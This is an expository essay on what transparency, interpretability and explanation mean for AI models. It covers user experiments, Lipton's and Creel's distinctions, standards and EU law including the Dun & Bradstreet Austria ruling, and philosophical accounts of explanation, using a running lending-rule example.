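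Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. The fourth experiment supports this, because telling people that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual removed the clear model's disadvantage. In the first two experiments, people who saw the clear model with eight features, which presented the most information, also did worst at simulating the model, following it and estimating prices, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

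In the first experiment, participants said they were slightly more confident in the clear two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they followed both equally closely. A questionnaire about trust would therefore have been a poor guide to what they did. In the second experiment, confidence in the two models did not differ significantly.

These results make it hard to treat "interpretable" as a single property. Being able to simulate a model easily did not make people follow it more closely when it was right, and seeing its workings sometimes made them worse at correcting it when it was wrong. But the experiments used only linear models of apartment prices, and the participants were not experts. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of $50,000 or more in how closely people followed the model, so it might have missed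 a smaller benefit. Judges or doctors who used the same model every day might also learn where it fails.

Other studies have been more favourable to simple models. Erasmus and colleagues cite work by Lage and colleagues and by Narayanan and colleagues in which linear models and short lists of rules did well with people. These results need not conflict with the apartment experiments, since the clear two-feature model also did best there when people had to predict the model's output.

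A later review by Hoffman, which Afroogh and colleagues describe, examined the explanations that AI systems give their users. From 165 articles published between 2019 and 2021, it selected 34 systems that generated explanations themselves, and sorted the explanations into seven categories. Most gave people little help in making sense of the AI. The most helpful category, in which the user and the system interact and adapt, was the least used. If that is correct, whether a model is interpretable may matter less than whether people can question it and experiment with it.

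Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning people about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate first, and showing a model's workings on request. They do not conclude that designers should hide how models work. They point out that they could design a case to mislead participants only because they could read the model and see that it overvalued bathrooms. The transparency that helped the researchers find this flaw also made participants less likely to correct for it.

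## Transparent: the senses used in research, standards and law

"Transparent" can mean that people can understand how a system works, or that an organisation has disclosed information about it. The "clear" models in the apartment experiments met both conditions, because they were simple enough to follow and the researchers chose to show their workings. A system can also meet only one, as when a company publishes every parameter of a network that nobody understands or keeps a three-line scoring rule secret.

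In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif points out a further ambiguity. Some writers treat transparency as a property of an AI system, and others as the situation of the people who want to know something about the system. The research definitions collected in *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* (Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues, 2022) vary in this way. Tomsett and colleagues define transparency as how much information a system provides about its workings and training data. Mittelstadt and colleagues define it as a functional understanding of the model, which only a person can have.

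### Lipton's three levels

Lipton is concerned with understanding the mechanism, and he distinguishes three levels at which people might do so:

- **Simulatability** concerns the whole model. A person can work through every calculation in reasonable time, as with the lending rule.
- **Decomposability** concerns the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
- **Algorithmic transparency** concerns the training. People understand the learning algorithm well enough to prove, for example, that it will settle on a single solution.

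Simulatability can mean that a person can keep the whole model in mind, or that a person can work out a single prediction by hand. A large model may meet only the second standard. Suppose a lender uses a decision tree in which every applicant answers ten yes-or-no questions, and each answer determines the next question. The full tree can contain 1,023 questions, far too many to keep in mind, but anyone could work out one applicant's result by answering ten of them.

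Decomposability is less secure than it looks, even in a linear model, where the weights seem to have a plain meaning. Lipton warns that these weights can depend on which other features the model includes. For example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also has indicators for being old, very young or immunodeficient, presumably because people at high risk are more likely to get vaccinated.

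A system can be transparent at one level and not at another:

| System | Can a person simulate it? | Do its parts have a plain meaning? | Do people understand its training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model that uses 10,000 word counts | No | Yes | Yes |
| The lending rule, with its conditions labelled only A, B and C | Yes | No | Depends on where the rule came from |
| Deep network that classifies photographs | No | Only the inputs | No |

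This complicates the popular claim that linear models are more transparent than deep networks. Lipton accepts the claim for algorithmic transparency. But to predict as well as a network that can work from raw data, a linear model often needs features that specialists have combined and transformed until they mean little to anyone else. Choosing between the two may therefore mean giving up one kind of transparency to get another. Lipton adds that humans have none of the three kinds, so a bank officer who decides on loans by judgement is no more transparent in these senses than a network.

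Later writers have kept Lipton's terms but changed what they mean. The 2019 survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, makes the levels cumulative, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This does not follow from Lipton's definitions. For example, anyone can simulate a rule that requires an applicant to meet two of the conditions A, B and C without knowing that A stands for a high income or how the lender arrived at the rule.

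*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) credits Lipton for its categories, but calls a model algorithmically transparent if the mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. This definition comes close to requiring only access to the process rather than an understanding of it, so a deep network with published weights would seem to qualify. The network does not qualify under Lipton's definition, because nobody can guarantee in advance that its training will work on a new problem.

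### Creel's three kinds

Lipton devised his levels for trained models. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, also considers the software that scientists write for themselves, and distinguishes three things a person can know about it:

- **Functional transparency** is knowing which algorithm the system follows, meaning the high-level rules that turn its inputs into outputs.
- **Structural transparency** is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm.
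- **Run transparency** is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with the data and hardware actually used.

In Ana's case, someone with functional transparency knows the two-out-of-three rule. Someone with structural transparency knows whether the program counts conditions or looks up each applicant in a list. Someone with run transparency knows what was in Ana's file when the program read it. Suppose a clerk had wrongly recorded her debt as high. The lender would still have refused her, and studying the rule and the code would not reveal the mistake. But the mistake would matter to her, because with high debt on file, a high income alone would not get her approved.

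Creel argues that each kind of transparency can occur without the others. Astronomers who send telescopes up on balloons may fully understand their algorithm and code, but if cosmic rays flip bits in the equipment and corrupt the data from one flight, they lack run transparency for that flight. A researcher who can trace how every unit in a small neural network responds to an image has some structural knowledge, but may still be unable to say what rule the network uses to classify images.

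People can lack functional transparency even for programs they wrote. Climate models combine smaller models of the oceans, clouds, ice and vegetation, and programmers often add patches that make the parts work together but have no basis in theory. Each patch may be readable, but after enough of them the system may no longer follow the algorithm its description suggests.

Another of Creel's examples suggests that the kinds are less independent than she claims. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, ran the same model in two standard software packages. Comparing the results exposed coding errors that researchers in the field had not known about. Creel uses this to show how errors can persist in code that nobody fully understands. But until the scientists found the errors, they were also slightly wrong about what the software was calculating, so knowing which algorithm a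 program really follows can depend on knowing how its code works.

Creel also criticises Lipton's idea of stepping through a calculation. If a program returns an error message whenever an application is blank, anyone can follow that path, but they would learn almost nothing about the program. Even being able to follow every path one at a time would not be enough to understand how the parts work together.

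Creel uses her distinctions to explain what existing methods achieve. Google researchers adjusted images until an image classifier strongly classed them as dumbbells, and the results included parts of arms, apparently because the training photographs had shown people lifting the weights. Creel counts this as run transparency because it revealed something about the data. She says LIME, which fits a simple formula around one prediction, provides a type of functional transparency. This is generous because, as she acknowledges, the original model never builds such a formula, so LIME can indicate which inputs mattered without identifying the algorithm that used them.

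### Access without explanation, and explanation without access

Creel leaves aside opacity caused by a company or government concealing information. Other writers use "transparency" to mean disclosure. Rozario and Čevora (2023), in *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for*, define transparency as how accessible a system's internal mechanics, training and predictions are to a user, a definition they take from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. By this definition, a perfectly transparent system would be one whose source code and training data are all shared.

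Rozario and Čevora, who work for a consultancy, think users should ask for this kind of transparency instead of explanations, because it allows independent testing. They compare AI systems to medicines, which people trust because of clinical trials. They also argue that transparency is the only one of the three properties that people can measure objectively. That is plausible if measuring it means checking whether a company has released its code, weights and data, but this doesn't measure what anyone has learned from them.

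Suppose the lender replaces its rule with a network of 50 million weights and publishes them all. Ana can download the file, but no number in it is a reason for refusing her loan application. An engineer could use the file to run her application again with a high income and see whether the result changes. That would help her, but the explanation would come from the test, which the engineer could also run through a website without seeing the weights.

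Experts with complete access face a milder version of the problem. Méloux and colleagues could inspect every weight of their tiny XOR network but still could not narrow its explanations down to one. In *Seeing without knowing* (2016), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticise the more general assumption that seeing a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it.

Disclosure can also change what a model measures. Lipton notes that people can improve their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before. This lowers their debt ratio without making them better able to repay. A lender therefore has a reason other than hiding unfairness to keep some details private.

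Conversely, a secret system can have a useful explanation. The lender could refuse to release its code but tell Ana that either a high income or high savings would have been enough. This explanation is true, and she can understand it and act on it. In Lipton's medical example, a diagnostic model shows similar past cases to support its answer. A doctor may find these cases informative even though they don't show how the model works.

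Without access, Ana cannot tell from the letter whether the lender's statement is true. She could test it by applying again after saving more, which is slow, or a regulator could submit test applications. Access is valuable mainly because it lets someone other than the lender check whether the explanation is faithful.

### Definitions from NIST, ISO and the OECD

Standards bodies mostly define transparency as access to information. The most widely used definitions come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

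| Document | Word | Meaning | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 (2023) | Transparency | Information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it; answers "what happened" | Access |
| | Explainability | A representation of the mechanisms behind the system's operation; answers "how" | An account of the mechanism |
| | Interpretability | The meaning of the output in the context of the system's purpose; answers "why" | An output and its user |
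| ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | Transparency of an organisation | It communicates appropriate activities and decisions to stakeholders in a way they can understand | Communication |
| | Transparency of a system | Appropriate information about the system is available to stakeholders | Access |
| | Explainability | The system can express the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand; answers "why" | An explanation output |
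| ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) | Explainability | An objective that different stakeholders have for a system's behaviour and results, with guidance on methods for meeting it | Methods and outputs |
| OECD AI Principles (2019, revised 2024) | Transparency and explainability | Those who build or run AI should provide meaningful information, including, "where feasible and useful", on the factors and logic behind an output | Access and explanation |

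NIST and ISO disagree about whether "explainability" refers to how an AI system made a decision or why. NIST uses the term for how, and uses "interpretability" for why. ISO/IEC 22989 uses it for why, but does not require the answer to show that the decision was the best one. The ISO definition is closer to the philosophy of science, where explanations usually answer why-questions. Its qualification matches the distinction between explaining a decision and justifying it.

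NIST's scheme is hard to apply even to the lending rule. "What happened" is that the lender refused Ana. "How" is presumably that the program required two conditions and found only one met. But that also explains why the lender refused her. NIST might say that "why" refers to what the refusal means to Ana, for instance that the lender considers her too likely to miss payments. That is useful, but a researcher would probably call it background to the decision or part of a justification.

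Both sets of definitions also conflict with research usage. Lipton associates transparency with how a model works, which NIST assigns to explainability. Rudin uses "interpretable" to describe a model's form, whereas NIST uses it for the meaning of an output. Under NIST's definition, a network that nobody can follow could be interpretable if its users knew what its scores meant and what to do with them. A company could also make that network transparent in the ISO sense by publishing suitable information about its data, performance and limitations, even though the network would fail all three of Lipton's tests.

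The OECD does not distinguish between "transparency" and "explainability", the two words in its heading, and it places the requirement on the people responsible for a system rather than on the system itself. It asks them for information that helps people understand and challenge outputs. The phrase "where feasible and useful" allows considerable discretion, since a company with a very complex model can argue that describing its logic is not feasible.

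### What the AI Act requires

Lawyers and engineers can also mean different things by "transparent". Graziani and colleagues say that in EU legislation it means giving meaningful information about a system's underlying logic, whereas developers take it to mean that they can simulate the system or take it apart. In their comparison with a car, an engineer would think of the pistons and a legislator of what a driver needs to know to start, steer and stop.

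Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) argue in *Bridging the Transparency Gap* that XAI research treats transparency as an end in itself, while the law treats it as a means to other ends, such as holding somebody responsible when a system causes harm. They were writing about a draft of the EU's AI Act, but the description also fits the final text.

Article 13 covers high-risk systems, which include many used in employment, education and credit. Providers, the organisations that develop these systems, must make their operation transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions on matters such as the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight.

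This duty requires providers to build systems in a certain way and hand over certain information, but not to explain any particular decision. It gives Ana nothing directly, because the information goes to the lender. A neural network that fails Lipton's tests could probably meet the requirement if the lender had good instructions for reading its scores.

Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the part the AI system played and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer used the output of certain high-risk systems to make the decision, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and it does not include access to the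 model. The deployer's duty is to deliver a product, an explanation of one decision, though the deployer has to do some explaining to produce it.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the dates for high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and August 2028 for those covered by Annex I, which concerns product safety. Credit assessment is among the postponed Annex III uses, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so Article 13 applies to credit systems from 2 December 2027.

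It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The amended *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date but postpones the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying high-risk systems and the duties that apply to those systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the general date appears to apply. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that make a credit system high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A lender could argue that nobody can use the right before then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers would have expressly postponed the article if they had wanted to.

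Where the lending rule came from may also matter, although the outcome for Ana is the same either way. A recital to the Act, which guides its interpretation, excludes systems that only carry out rules defined by people. If a manager wrote the rule, Ana may have no rights under Article 86. She would then have to rely on data protection law, which applies whether or not a program counts as AI.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

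The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. When a company makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means, Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Gyevnar and colleagues noted in 2023 that lawyers disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, and that no court had settled the matter. The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

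A mobile phone company refused a customer, whom the Court calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring company, found that she was not creditworthy. An Austrian court held in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not told her enough. The company had said little more than that it gave equal weight to certain social and demographic data. The score it disclosed to her also indicated that her credit was very good, so it could hardly explain the refusal.

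When CK tried to enforce the ruling, a court in Vienna appointed an expert to say what the company should disclose. The expert said it should disclose CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the company would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

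The Court of Justice began with the word "meaningful". It observed that some language versions of the GDPR emphasise that the information should be useful or relevant, and others that it should be important, while the English and German words can also suggest that it should be intelligible. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It then reasoned that the information should help people exercise their right to contest automated decisions, which they cannot do effectively unless they understand the reasons for those decisions.

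It concluded that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The company must explain the procedure and principles that it "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough.

The Court interpreted this part of Article 15, the "right of access", as a right to a product, namely an explanation. Handing over the algorithm would give CK access but would not fulfil the duty. Neither would Gilpin and colleagues' list of every operation and parameter in a network. The words "actually applied" also require the explanation to be faithful, so a plausible account of how credit scores usually work is not enough if the company calculated this one differently.

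The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and it works fairly well for contesting a decision. But counterfactuals can leave out facts that mattered, as they left out Ana's debt, so whether one is enough should depend on what the person needs to challenge the decision.

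Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. As MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports, a company that believes this must disclose the method to an authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests. The Court took the same approach to data about other people, such as the list of scores the expert wanted. An official may therefore see the formula and check the explanation against it, even when the applicant cannot.

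The ruling can also apply when a lender buys its credit scores from another company. In an earlier case about the German company SCHUFA, the Court held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, this is so when another company "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to enter into a contract. If Ana's lender bought its scores and almost always followed them, the scoring company could not refuse to explain itself on the grounds that the lender had made the decision.

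If Ana lives in the EU and the lender's program decides alone, the lender could probably comply in a few sentences. It would have to tell her that it looks at income, savings and debt, that it approves people who meet two of the three conditions, and that, according to its records, she meets only the debt condition. The Court's objection to formulas would not prevent this, because the lending rule is simple enough to state in full. A lender that uses a large network has the same duty but no such rule to state, so it would have to find a short account of what the network did with her data and be able to show a court that the account is true.

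## Whether explanations of AI models are scientific explanations

Since the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling, a company that scores people's credit has to tell them truthfully how it reached the result. If a large neural network calculated the score, philosophers disagree about whether anyone can explain it the way scientists explain the length of a shadow. Páez argued in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that this is mostly impossible for opaque models, because a scientific explanation has to be true and people lack the access to a network's workings that a true one would require. Erasmus and colleagues replied that we can already explain networks, because complexity makes an explanation harder to understand but doesn't stop it from being an explanation.

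### Explaining a mammogram classifier

Erasmus and colleagues apply four accounts of explanation to neural networks: Hempel's deductive-nomological model, his model for statistical laws, Salmon's causal account, and the more recent "new mechanist" account. New mechanists explain a phenomenon by describing the entities and activities that regularly produce it. For example, to explain how cells make proteins, they would describe the molecules involved and what each one does, from the first binding to the release of the finished protein.

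None of these accounts limits how complex an explanation can be. Suppose a steel ball rolls across a table because somebody has brought a magnet near it and magnets attract steel. We could replace this simple law L with several detailed laws about magnetic force, friction and motion. If the detailed laws entail L, and L and the facts E entail that the ball moves (x), then the detailed laws and the facts entail it too:

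If L₁, …, Lₙ ⊢ L and L, E ⊢ x, then L₁, …, Lₙ, E ⊢ x

The new argument is longer, but it is still a deduction from laws and facts. Erasmus and colleagues make similar arguments for the other three accounts and call the general claim the indefeasibility thesis.

Their main example is a network that classifies the density of breast tissue in mammograms. Dense tissue is a risk factor for cancer. Researchers trained the network on 41,479 images, and in testing it agreed with experts 77 per cent of the time across four categories of density. A deductive-nomological explanation of why it classed one image as dense would go like this:

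1. List the numbers that represent the image.
2. List every weight and connection in the network's 18 layers.
3. Calculate the network's output for each category.
4. Apply the rule that the network chooses the most probable category.

A much smaller network shows how the deduction works. Suppose the lender's network calculates two scores and outputs the option with the higher score. The approval score is the number of conditions the applicant meets, and the refusal score is always 1.5. Ana's approval score is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, which is less than 1.5, so the network outputs a refusal. The explanation of the mammogram result has the same form but uses millions of weights.

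Erasmus and colleagues accept that nobody could follow that explanation. In their view, an account is an explanation if it accurately describes the world in one of the four ways, whether or not it satisfies anyone. If so, the supposed trade-off between a model's accuracy and its explainability is a trade-off between its accuracy and how easily people can understand the explanation.

This shows that complexity alone does not make a network inexplicable, and that Hempel's model applies to networks. But the flagpole problem, the model's best-known defect, arises here too, so the deduction may not be an explanation. Someone who knows the small network's weights and that it refused Ana despite her low debt can deduce that her income and savings are both low. Her score for approval must be below 1.5, and her low debt already contributes 1, so the other two conditions contribute nothing. The refusal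 does not, however, explain why her income is low.

### Páez's objections

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez replies that calling opaque models scientifically explainable is "either trivial or false". It is trivial if an explanation is whatever produced the output, whether or not anyone knows what that was, and false if an explanation is a true description that somebody can give. Erasmus and colleagues say they mean descriptions that scientists give, so only the charge of falsity applies to them.

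Páez supports it partly by arguing that nobody can verify the weights in a network's hidden layers, which lie between its input and its output. Many different sets of weights would predict equally well, so he concludes that we cannot tell which set produced a given output. But anyone with access to the trained network can read its weights, even though the training data do not determine them. Reading them may still not reveal which procedure the network carries out, as with the XOR networks.

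He also says that a network may give different outputs for the same input, but later says that a trained network does not behave randomly. The later statement is correct for a network like the mammogram classifier, which has fixed weights and makes no random choices when it classifies an image.

Páez's objection about laws is more serious. Hempel held that a law must be general and cannot merely summarise a finite number of particular facts. Páez says that a description of a trained network is such a summary, because it lists the values of particular weights. One could reply that these weights determine an output for every possible applicant, including people who will never apply, and so support the claim that the lender would have approved Ana if her income had been high. The fact that everyone on the Greensbury School Board is bald supports no similar claim, because joining the board would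 not make anyone bald.

Still, the lending rule is not a law of nature, because it holds only as long as the lender uses a system built or trained to follow it. Explaining why Ana was refused is more like explaining why a vending machine rejected a coin. Such an explanation can be good, but it does not strictly meet Hempel's conditions.

Páez is also right about the statistical account. Hempel used it to explain individual events, whereas Erasmus and colleagues use it to explain why the mammogram classifier is accurate. They propose to treat details of the classifier's training as statistical laws, but do not state any such law or derive the 77 per cent from one. If we instead try to explain a single classification, the classifier's accuracy is a reason to expect a correct answer but does not explain how the classifier reached it.

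### Understanding through approximate models

Páez would prefer researchers to speak of "understandable AI" and to judge their methods by what people can do with them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Henk de Regt, in which a student knows that carbon dioxide causes global warming but doesn't understand why, because she knows nothing about the greenhouse effect. Someone who understood could say what would happen under different conditions. People can also show that they understand a system by repairing, improving or exploiting it. Researchers can test these abilities, as they did when they asked people to predict the apartment prices a model would give.

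On this view, a surrogate model can help people understand a network even though it is not strictly true of the network. Páez takes from Catherine Elgin the idea that a model can be "true enough" for its purpose. Scientists routinely use idealised models that leave out or distort some features of what they study.

Suppose that, according to a surrogate for the lending rule, the lender approves anyone with low debt who has a high income or high savings. This is false, because the lender also approves people with a high income, high savings and high debt. But the surrogate is right about the other seven of the eight possible applicants. The one exception differs from Ana in all three conditions, so the surrogate will correctly predict the result if Ana changes only one or two of them.

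We can also turn this surrogate into a true statement by saying where it applies. Among applicants who differ from Ana in at most two conditions, the lender approves exactly those who have low debt and meet at least one other condition. Someone who thinks explanations must be true can accept this version, so the dispute about truth is narrower than it first appears. But with a large network, nobody may know where the approximation fails.

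Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that most XAI methods produce something like a scientific model, which describes a system roughly and works only within certain limits. Newton's physics is good enough for most engineering but fails when engineers need great precision at very large or very small scales. Physicists know roughly where it fails, but XAI researchers seldom test where their approximations stop working before presenting them as explanations to people who cannot check them.

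Some approximations also have the wrong form for what they describe. Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow Miller's example of someone who thinks an insect with six legs and four wings is a bee. If it had three wings, they would still think it was a bee, reasoning that it had probably lost one. If it had two, they might decide it was a fly. They would call it a spider only if it had eight legs and no wings. A linear formula gives the number of wings a single weight, so it cannot represent a judgement in which the effect of losing a wing depends on how many are left and on the number of legs.

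Páez's evidence for surrogates is not very strong. His main example is a set of short if-then lists for estimating patients' risk of stroke. But a program learned these lists from data, and they predicted strokes about as well as some more complicated models trained on the same data. They are therefore the kind of alternative to an opaque model that Rudin recommends. Someone who uses such a list correctly shows that they understand it, but this is no evidence that they understand any opaque model.

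### Everyday questions and classifications

Mittelstadt and colleagues also doubt that scientific explanation is the right standard. Most people who ask about an AI system want to know about a particular decision or model, and an answer need not appeal to laws of nature. Mittelstadt and colleagues draw on Miller's review of how people explain things to each other, according to which people usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, expect to hear only one or two of the causes, and want to be able to ask follow-up questions. An approximate model does not provide any of this. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare it to a do-it-yourself kit from which an expert can work out the answers to many questions.

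If the officer hands Ana the surrogate rule, for example, Ana has to work out that either a high income or high savings would have been enough. If she asks why the lender refused her rather than approving her, telling her this directly would be more helpful. Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore prefer methods that search for a changed version of the case with a different result. They concede that one changed case may be irrelevant to what the person wants to know.

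This is a good criticism of how people present surrogates, but it does not show that approximate models cannot explain. Newton's theory explains the tides even though it is not exactly true. A physicist who uses it still has to select the relevant part and put it in terms the listener understands.

Juan Durán makes a different complaint in his 2021 paper on medicine, *Dissecting scientific explanation in AI (sXAI)*. He argues that people have long interpreted classifications as explanations and should separate the two. For example, if the lender tells Ana that it refused her because its system classed her as high-risk, it has only restated the system's output. A program that highlights part of a mammogram and labels it "dense" has only added a second classification, and a doctor can still ask why the network classed that part as dense. Durán thinks a genuine scientific explanation of an AI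 output needs an explanans, an explanandum and a relation by which the first explains the second. Several philosophers have proposed accounts of that relation.

### A feature attribution under the manipulationist account

One proposal uses Woodward's interventionist (or manipulationist) account. To explain why a variable Y has the value y, we need a generalisation about how Y depends on another variable X, and the fact that X has the value x. The generalisation must be at least approximately true. It must correctly give y when X is x, and a different value of Y for at least one other value of X.

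Buijsman applies this account to AI. According to Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Buijsman argues that good explanations show what would happen in counterfactual cases, provided that these cases reveal a pattern that generalises. He also prefers more abstract variables, which cover more cases and are easier to keep in mind. According to *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024), McDonnell similarly draws on philosophy to argue that explanations of AI should be contrastive, focus on interventions people can act on, and cite robust causal dependence.

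The lending rule easily meets this standard, since it correctly gives the result for all eight possible applicants. Ana's Shapley values are a harder case. When we compared her with an applicant who met all three conditions, they were −1/2 for income, −1/2 for savings and 0 for debt. Suppose we treat these as a generalisation, in which a low income and low savings each reduce the output by half. The formula then gives these results:

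| Application | Formula | Lender |
|---|---|---|
| Ana as she is | 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 | 0 (refused) |
| Ana with a high income | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 | 1 (approved) |
| Ana with high savings | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 | 1 (approved) |
| Ana with both | 1 | 1 (approved) |

The formula is wrong about both single changes, the ones Ana would most want to know about. It has to be right about the last row, because that applicant is the baseline and Shapley values always add up to the difference from the baseline. If we restricted the generalisation to the first and last rows, it would barely meet the manipulationist standard. But we would learn from it only that the lender would approve Ana if she had both a high income and high savings, and dividing the difference into halves would add nothing to that.

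A more careful reader cannot work out the effects of single changes from the scores either, because the lender that offers half a loan for a high income has the same scores. A score of −1/2 for income does mean that changing income affects the result in at least one of the comparisons behind the score. This could help somebody find an explanation, but the scores do not contain one from which Ana could learn what a single change would do.

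A counterfactual explanation does better, but how much better depends on the feature. If income can only be high or low, and the lender would have approved Ana with a high income, we have a complete generalisation about how her income affects the decision when everything else stays the same. If the lender records income in pounds, and we know only that it refuses someone at £30,000 and would approve them at £45,000, we can't tell what it would do at £40,000. According to Páez, Buijsman writes that "a counterfactual is only helpful when it suggests a reasonable generalization."

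An experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, described by Páez, provides some support for this. Participants received advice from a system. Those who saw only counterfactuals were no better at identifying the decisive factor, or at predicting the system's advice in new situations, than those who saw no explanation. Those who saw rules were better at identifying the factor but no better at predicting new advice. Stating a generalisation therefore seems to help, but it doesn't guarantee that people can use it.

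### A mechanistic finding under the same account

Rabiza thinks we can explain neural networks the way new mechanists explain cells and brains. Researchers first break the network's behaviour down into smaller tasks, then find the components that perform them. They may also put the components back together in a model to check that they produce the behaviour.

His clearest example is a 2021 study by Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, who examined the units that respond to curves in an image network. They traced the connections from earlier layers and found that some units detect simple local patterns, later units combine these into lines, and still later units combine the lines into curves. The researchers then set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow this scheme. When they showed artificial images to both networks, the handmade curve detectors responded much like the trained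 ones.

This finding meets the manipulationist standard for one question: why a circuit of this kind detects curves. The generalisation describes how the response depends on the connections between earlier units. The researchers manipulated this supposed cause by setting those connections in a blank network, which produced the response they expected.

Rabiza also takes the match as evidence that the researchers correctly described the original network. This needs more support, because two networks can give the same answers through different steps, as the XOR networks did. The researchers' case is stronger because they copied the scheme from connections they found in the original, but a more direct test would be to change the early units in the original network and check whether the curve detectors respond as the scheme predicts. Such a test failed for the 12 neurons that seemed to help Yavuz's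 model name capital cities, so it would be false to generalise that their values determine the city.

The explanation is also limited to curve detectors. It does not explain why the network gave a particular photograph its label, just as knowing how the retina detects edges would not explain why someone recognised a friend.

Rabiza's other example is work at Anthropic by Bricken and colleagues, who broke down a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 "features", which are patterns of activity across neurons. A human evaluator found the features much easier to interpret than single neurons. Activating a feature also changed the model's behaviour in predictable ways. On the manipulationist account, the second result matters more. A high interpretability score would not be enough by itself, because Heap and colleagues found that random models can produce high scores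 too.

### Do explanations of networks have to be causal?

Páez denies that neural networks contain mechanisms. The signals between artificial neurons are numbers, and he thinks calling them causes is only an analogy with biology. Electrical events in the computer's circuits do cause one another, but nobody can match each event to a step in the calculation, and each run may use different physical parts. Some mechanists would agree with him, because they require an explanation to include every relevant physical component. Most networks run as large matrix calculations on ordinary chips, without a separate physical part for each neuron.

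Rabiza replies that we can treat a description of a network as a "mechanism sketch", which deliberately leaves out some physical details. The same network can run on many kinds of hardware, provided they can keep the necessary states distinct. The missing details matter only in special cases, such as when a phone is too slow to run a large model properly.

A mathematical function does not cause anything, as Páez says, but a computer running the function does. If an engineer changes a weight stored in the lender's system, the lender may approve people it would otherwise have refused. The manipulationist account requires only this kind of dependence. Salmon's account requires a physical process that can carry a mark from one place to another, and a list of weights does not describe such a process. But if that ruled out explanations of neural networks, it would also rule out explaining a wrong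 total in a spreadsheet by a mistake in a formula, which seems too strict.

Páez says that Woodward's account would have suited Erasmus and colleagues better than the ones they chose. They set it aside because Woodward judges an explanation partly by how deep or satisfying it is, and they want to keep such judgements out of the definition. This is not a strong reason, since they could adopt Woodward's minimum conditions and treat depth separately.

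### Letting the user specify the kind of explanation

Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, use van Fraassen's theory instead. Designers of explanation methods usually decide in advance what form the output will take, such as a linear formula or a decision tree. Naik and Turán suggest first finding out what kind of reason the user wants (van Fraassen's relevance relation), then designing a program that finds reasons of that kind. If no program can do this efficiently, they suggest that the designer show why.

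One of their examples is a neural network that classifies molecules. Chemists often explain a molecule's properties by its parts, so the relevance relation is that one structure is part of another. An existing method called GNNExplainer searches for a small part of the molecule that carries a lot of information about the network's answer. In another example, a lawyer wants arguments for and against a conclusion, and a program translates a probabilistic model's calculations into such arguments.

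Kitcher and Salmon objected that van Fraassen's account lets anything count as relevant, including the positions of the stars. Naik and Turán acknowledge that van Fraassen does not specify what counts as a relevance relation, and that leaving this to the user postpones part of the problem. But the objection has less force here, because they also require the explanation to match the model's behaviour near the case at hand. If a user asks for astrological reasons, we can change the applicant's star sign and run the model again, and if the result never changes, the star sign does not explain it.

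But a lender's badly designed model might use star signs as an input. Ana's star sign could then correctly explain why the lender refused her, even though it would not help predict whether she would have repaid. Whether a reason is relevant therefore depends on whether we want to explain the model or the world.

### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, proposes that we classify explanations in machine learning by what they explain and what they use to explain it. He distinguishes the part of the world that the data come from (S), the data (D), the function from inputs to outputs (F), the model that computes this function (M), and the procedure that trained the model (O). If the lender's program had learned its rule from past loans, people could ask questions like these:

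| Question | What the answer explains | What it could use |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the lender refuse Ana? | One output | The model (M) |
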